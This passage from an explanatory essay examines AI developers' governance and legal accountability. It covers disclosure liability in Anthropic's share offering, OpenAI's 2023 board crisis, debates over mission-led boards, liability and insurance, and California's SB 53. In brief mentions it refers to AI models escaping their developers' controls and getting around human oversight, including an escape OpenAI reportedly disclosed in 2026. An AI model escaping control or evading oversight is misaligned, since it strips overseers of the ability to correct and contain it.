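
Investors who bought shares issued under a registration statement can also sue for damages under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the statement contained an important falsehood or omitted an important fact that it should have included. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences, but its directors and the banks that handled the sale can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care (the due diligence defence).

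The title of LawAI's November 2026 commentary, which describes the disclosure risks of Anthropic's share sale as "due diligence in safety", seems to allude to this defence. A director who signs a document describing how Anthropic tests its models has a personal financial reason to make sure the tests take place. Frazier discussed the S-1 with Roberto Tallarita the same month in a podcast episode about Anthropic's experiment in corporate governance, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026).

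Suppose Anthropic had falsely told investors that outside experts tested every model before release. If the share price fell to $60 when the truth came out, someone who had bought 1,000 shares at $83 and still held them could claim up to $23,000, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes. The public offering raised about $81 billion before the banks bought extra shares, so if every buyer had a valid claim, the total would be about $22 billion, which even a very rich company would want to avoid paying.

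Vague warnings do not always protect a company either. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court in California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. If Anthropic knew that its models had escaped its controls, it would take a legal risk by telling investors only that they might escape.

However, a company can meet a duty to tell the truth about risks without reducing them. If it openly admits that it may release dangerous models, investors have little to sue over, and each additional warning makes a claim harder. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that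 the section says little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

Anthropic's S-1 contains a long list of warnings, but Mowshowitz thinks that it played down the danger and mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly. Shortly before the filing, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 per cent, according to the newsletter The State of AI. A company can be liable if it gives investors an opinion that it does not hold, or hides facts that undercut that opinion. Such a case against Anthropic would be difficult, because the company did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and one employee's estimate is not necessarily the company's.

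Section 11 is more useful against false claims about specific safeguards, such as who tested a model and when. Even then, damages would go to investors who lost money on their shares, and people injured by the model would have to bring claims under other laws.

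## Do these structures change what AI companies do, and what else could the law require?

These structures give a few people the legal power to put safety ahead of profit. But when OpenAI's nonprofit board used that power to remove the company's chief executive in November 2023, employees and investors forced it to reinstate him within five days. Scholars disagree about whether such boards have too little power or too much, and too few companies have them for the evidence to settle the question. Rules that apply to every developer depend less on who sits on its board, but they also have gaps.

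### The removal of Sam Altman

On the morning of 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. At noon, Altman learned on a video call that the board had removed him as chief executive and director. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

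Fried and Reiter (2026) show in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's board was in a very strong legal position. Its members chose their own successors, so investors could not vote them out. The capped-profit structure also let them run the business, apparently with no duty except to the mission. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which held 49 per cent of the subsidiary, heard about the dismissal only moments before it happened.

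Brockman resigned in protest, and investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company collapse. One of them answered, probably correctly as a matter of law, that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

On 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, signed it too. On 22 November the board gave in, although no court had ruled against it, and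 every director who had opposed Altman left except D'Angelo.

It is still unclear how much the dismissal had to do with safety. Press reports described worries that Altman was releasing products too quickly, but also personal tensions. The episode is therefore better evidence of whether the board could enforce a decision than of whether it would have made good decisions about dangerous models.

### Why legal control was not enough

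The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments under pressure from the stock market. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI had protected its board from traditional shareholders, of whom it had few, but not from "superstakeholders". These were employees and suppliers that OpenAI could not do without and that also stood to share in its profits.

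The employees had a lot of money at stake. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing those shares at zero. A sale that closed in February 2024, after Altman's return, valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The employees could also find other jobs easily. Microsoft's power came from its computers, and Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without them.

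The chapter presents this account as partly speculative. Employees may also have been loyal to Altman, or annoyed that the board explained itself so badly. The board could not run an AI company without staff, whatever the employees' motives were.

Even a board that cares only about the public may give in to such threats, as Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. In his example, a safety feature would add 10 units to a product's value to society but make the product less profitable. Unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature, an investor threatens to shut it down by withholding money. If the company closes, the product's value to society is zero.

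| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Board's choice without the threat | Board's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

The threat does the most damage in the last row, where the product is useful even without the feature and the board would rather release it than lose it. OpenAI's directors had even more reason to give in, because staff who left would have continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no power.

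One response is to change how employees are paid. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving them more shares if the company meets safety goals, as judged by an outside body such as Anthropic's LTBT. But share awards usually depend on about three years' performance, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another idea is to pay staff more in cash, raised by selling bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. But investors are unlikely to buy enough of these bonds to fund a frontier developer.

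### The risk of a board that does too much

Most critics worry that mission-minded directors will be too weak, but Fried and Reiter think they can also do too much. They looked for companies with outside investors that let self-appointed "guardians" override those investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. They found only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board whose independent directors would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about two decades. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value during the long fight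 that followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board nearly wiped out the investors, Altman kept his job, and Sutskever and other researchers known for caring about safety eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to people with money at risk would have caused either crisis. They also argue that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left most of this risk in place, because the nonprofit still chooses the directors.

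The comparison is useful but fits OpenAI poorly. Its investors had a bad week, but within three months the company was worth nearly three times as much as the year before. It is more plausible that the dismissal harmed the mission, although nobody knows whether the researchers would have stayed if the board had not dismissed Altman. The dismissal backfired because the board was too weak to carry it through, which supports the usual worry about weak guardians at least as well as a worry about strong ones.

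Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had reasons other than safety, and say they do not know whether guardians like OpenAI's are good for society. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because its failsafe lets shareholders overrule the trust. They expect this "kill switch" to discourage the trustees from acting rashly. They were writing before Anthropic's S-1. If the founders and employees now hold that power together, the switch protects outside investors much less than Fried and Reiter thought.

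### What the structures add to an ordinary company

Weiss doubts that the structures add much. He asks whether each part of the design should work in theory. He does not rely on what happened at OpenAI or Anthropic, because two companies are too few to separate the effects of a structure from the effects of everything else about them.

He accepts that directors with no money at stake have less reason to put the public at risk, but they may also know less about the technology than the founders do. They could miss a real danger, or block a safe and useful product because they distrust the people vouching for it. OpenAI's profit cap let its earliest investors earn up to 100 times their money, a limit too high to change most people's behaviour. A technology company that invests can also profit in ways the cap does not cover, for instance by selling computing power to the developer.

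Weiss also does not think a PBC offers much that an ordinary company lacks, because ordinary directors already have wide discretion and investors who care about safety can negotiate for a veto by contract. Unusual structures may put off investors and staff. Venture capitalists could demand a lower share price if they cannot control when the company is sold, and engineers may prefer a rival whose shares have no cap.

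His case is strongest for the typical startup, which needs investors more than they need it. He acknowledges that frontier developers are different. In October 2024, while the nonprofit still had full control, OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion from investors, and more people wanted to invest than it had room for. Some investors pushed for a simpler structure, so the old one had a drawback, but it did not stop the company from raising very large sums.

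The comparison with ordinary company law also leaves out the choice of directors. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust largely prevent investors from choosing them. For this reason, McDonnell and Rozenshtein find the two companies' structures more promising than a PBC alone in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a Lawfare article published before Rozenshtein's fellowship at LawAI. They draw on research into European businesses owned by foundations, which are especially common in Denmark. These businesses generally perform about as well financially as ordinary companies, often with less risk and more stability. Evidence on their social effects is more limited, but suggests that they do as well or better.

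That research covers far more companies than the studies of AI developers do, but its findings may not apply to those developers. Fried and Reiter examine Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, and find that its controlling foundation's mission is closely aligned with investors' interests. A foundation that wants its company to sell more medicine rarely has to choose between its mission and profit, whereas an AI developer may have to choose as soon as it finds a serious flaw in a valuable model.

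McDonnell and Rozenshtein see competition as a further problem. If OpenAI or Anthropic slows down and Google does not, the public may be no safer. A cautious company may also lose money and engineers to its rivals, and copy them to keep up. McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry most that regulators will trust an impressive structure and supervise the company less than they should.

### How much a handful of companies can show

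*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. Google is a useful comparison because it is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Lévesque concludes that all three companies choose money over mission when the two conflict, largely because AI costs so much to build. In *Coming Soon*, which announces the report, Lévesque (2026) also expects that selling shares to the public will weaken the missions further, but will give activists new ways to put pressure on the companies as shareholders.

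The need for capital convincingly explains much of what OpenAI has done. But even if three companies with different structures behave alike, competition may be hiding some effect of the structures. The conclusion is also too sweeping, since in February 2026 Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense at serious risk to its business, while OpenAI did not visibly resist. In a paper abstract carried by LexBlog, Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form", since OpenAI had the more elaborate structure.

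Goldblatt's explanation is plausible, and it points to a general problem with these comparisons. Founders who care about safety are more likely to choose an unusual structure, so a company may behave well because of its founders rather than its charter. Following one company over time does not solve this problem. OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 and 2025, but its size, its rivals and its need for money changed too.

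Researchers also have very few companies to study. Idris reports in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* that only four of 96 American generative AI startups in The Information's database were nonprofits or benefit corporations. Researchers can't randomly assign structures to frontier developers, and outsiders rarely hear when a board quietly discourages a release.

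The single case of November 2023 is enough to show that full legal control does not guarantee control in practice. Legal control still had some effect, because without it the board could not have dismissed Altman even for five days. OpenAI's safety committee has since obtained delays, which suggests that smaller interventions may succeed where an attempt to remove the chief executive failed.

### Rules that apply whatever a company's form

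Governments could use the law to strengthen these structures. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest giving companies with a preferred form of governance lighter regulation or better access to public contracts. At the extreme, a government could let only such companies develop AI, which would remove less cautious domestic competitors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would also consider letting regulators appoint one or a few directors, though not a majority. Those directors would learn things that regulators otherwise might not, but the other directors could still outvote them.

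Other rules don't change the board but set requirements for every developer. LawAI has worked mainly on rules of this kind, including outside audits, the subject of its February 2026 research article. An auditor with access to a company's records and staff can check whether the company follows its published safety policy. Audits could also help directors and trustees who now depend on the company's managers for information. That dependence is part of the competence problem that Weiss describes. The usual weakness of audits is that the company pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a client. A law can reduce that risk by setting standards for auditors and making them liable for careless work.

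In "The Case for AI Liability", on LawAI's blog, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should be liable for the harm they cause. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them, and regulators do not have to tell it how.

This incentive fails when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $50 billion and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can pay at most $50 billion, so its own expected cost is only $500 million. Spending $2 billion to remove the danger would prevent $10 billion of expected damage but leave shareholders $1.5 billion worse off.

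Limited liability creates this gap. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but victims normally cannot pursue them for the rest, and this applies to PBCs as well as ordinary companies. A developer can widen the gap by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money, because courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Mission-led boards and liability rules both address the gap. The board is supposed to count the full $10 billion even though shareholders would not have to pay it, while a liability rule is meant to make the company bear more of it.

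The law could require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital. Insurers would then have a reason to check safety before providing cover, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to help them set prices, and no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss. LawAI's blog has also published a more sceptical piece, "The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance". In a separate 2024 paper, Weil proposes extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that the company pays for the risk it took before it runs out of money. American courts might resist, since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss.

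Audits and liability may come too late if the danger arises before a model is on sale. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers part of this period. Large frontier developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

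These duties apply to an ordinary corporation, a PBC and a company under a nonprofit alike. They could have drawn attention to the kind of escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. But SB 53 relies on the company's own assessments. An earlier draft required annual outside audits, but the final law does not. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026, when its revenue was $33.2 billion, according to a filing that Lévesque cites.
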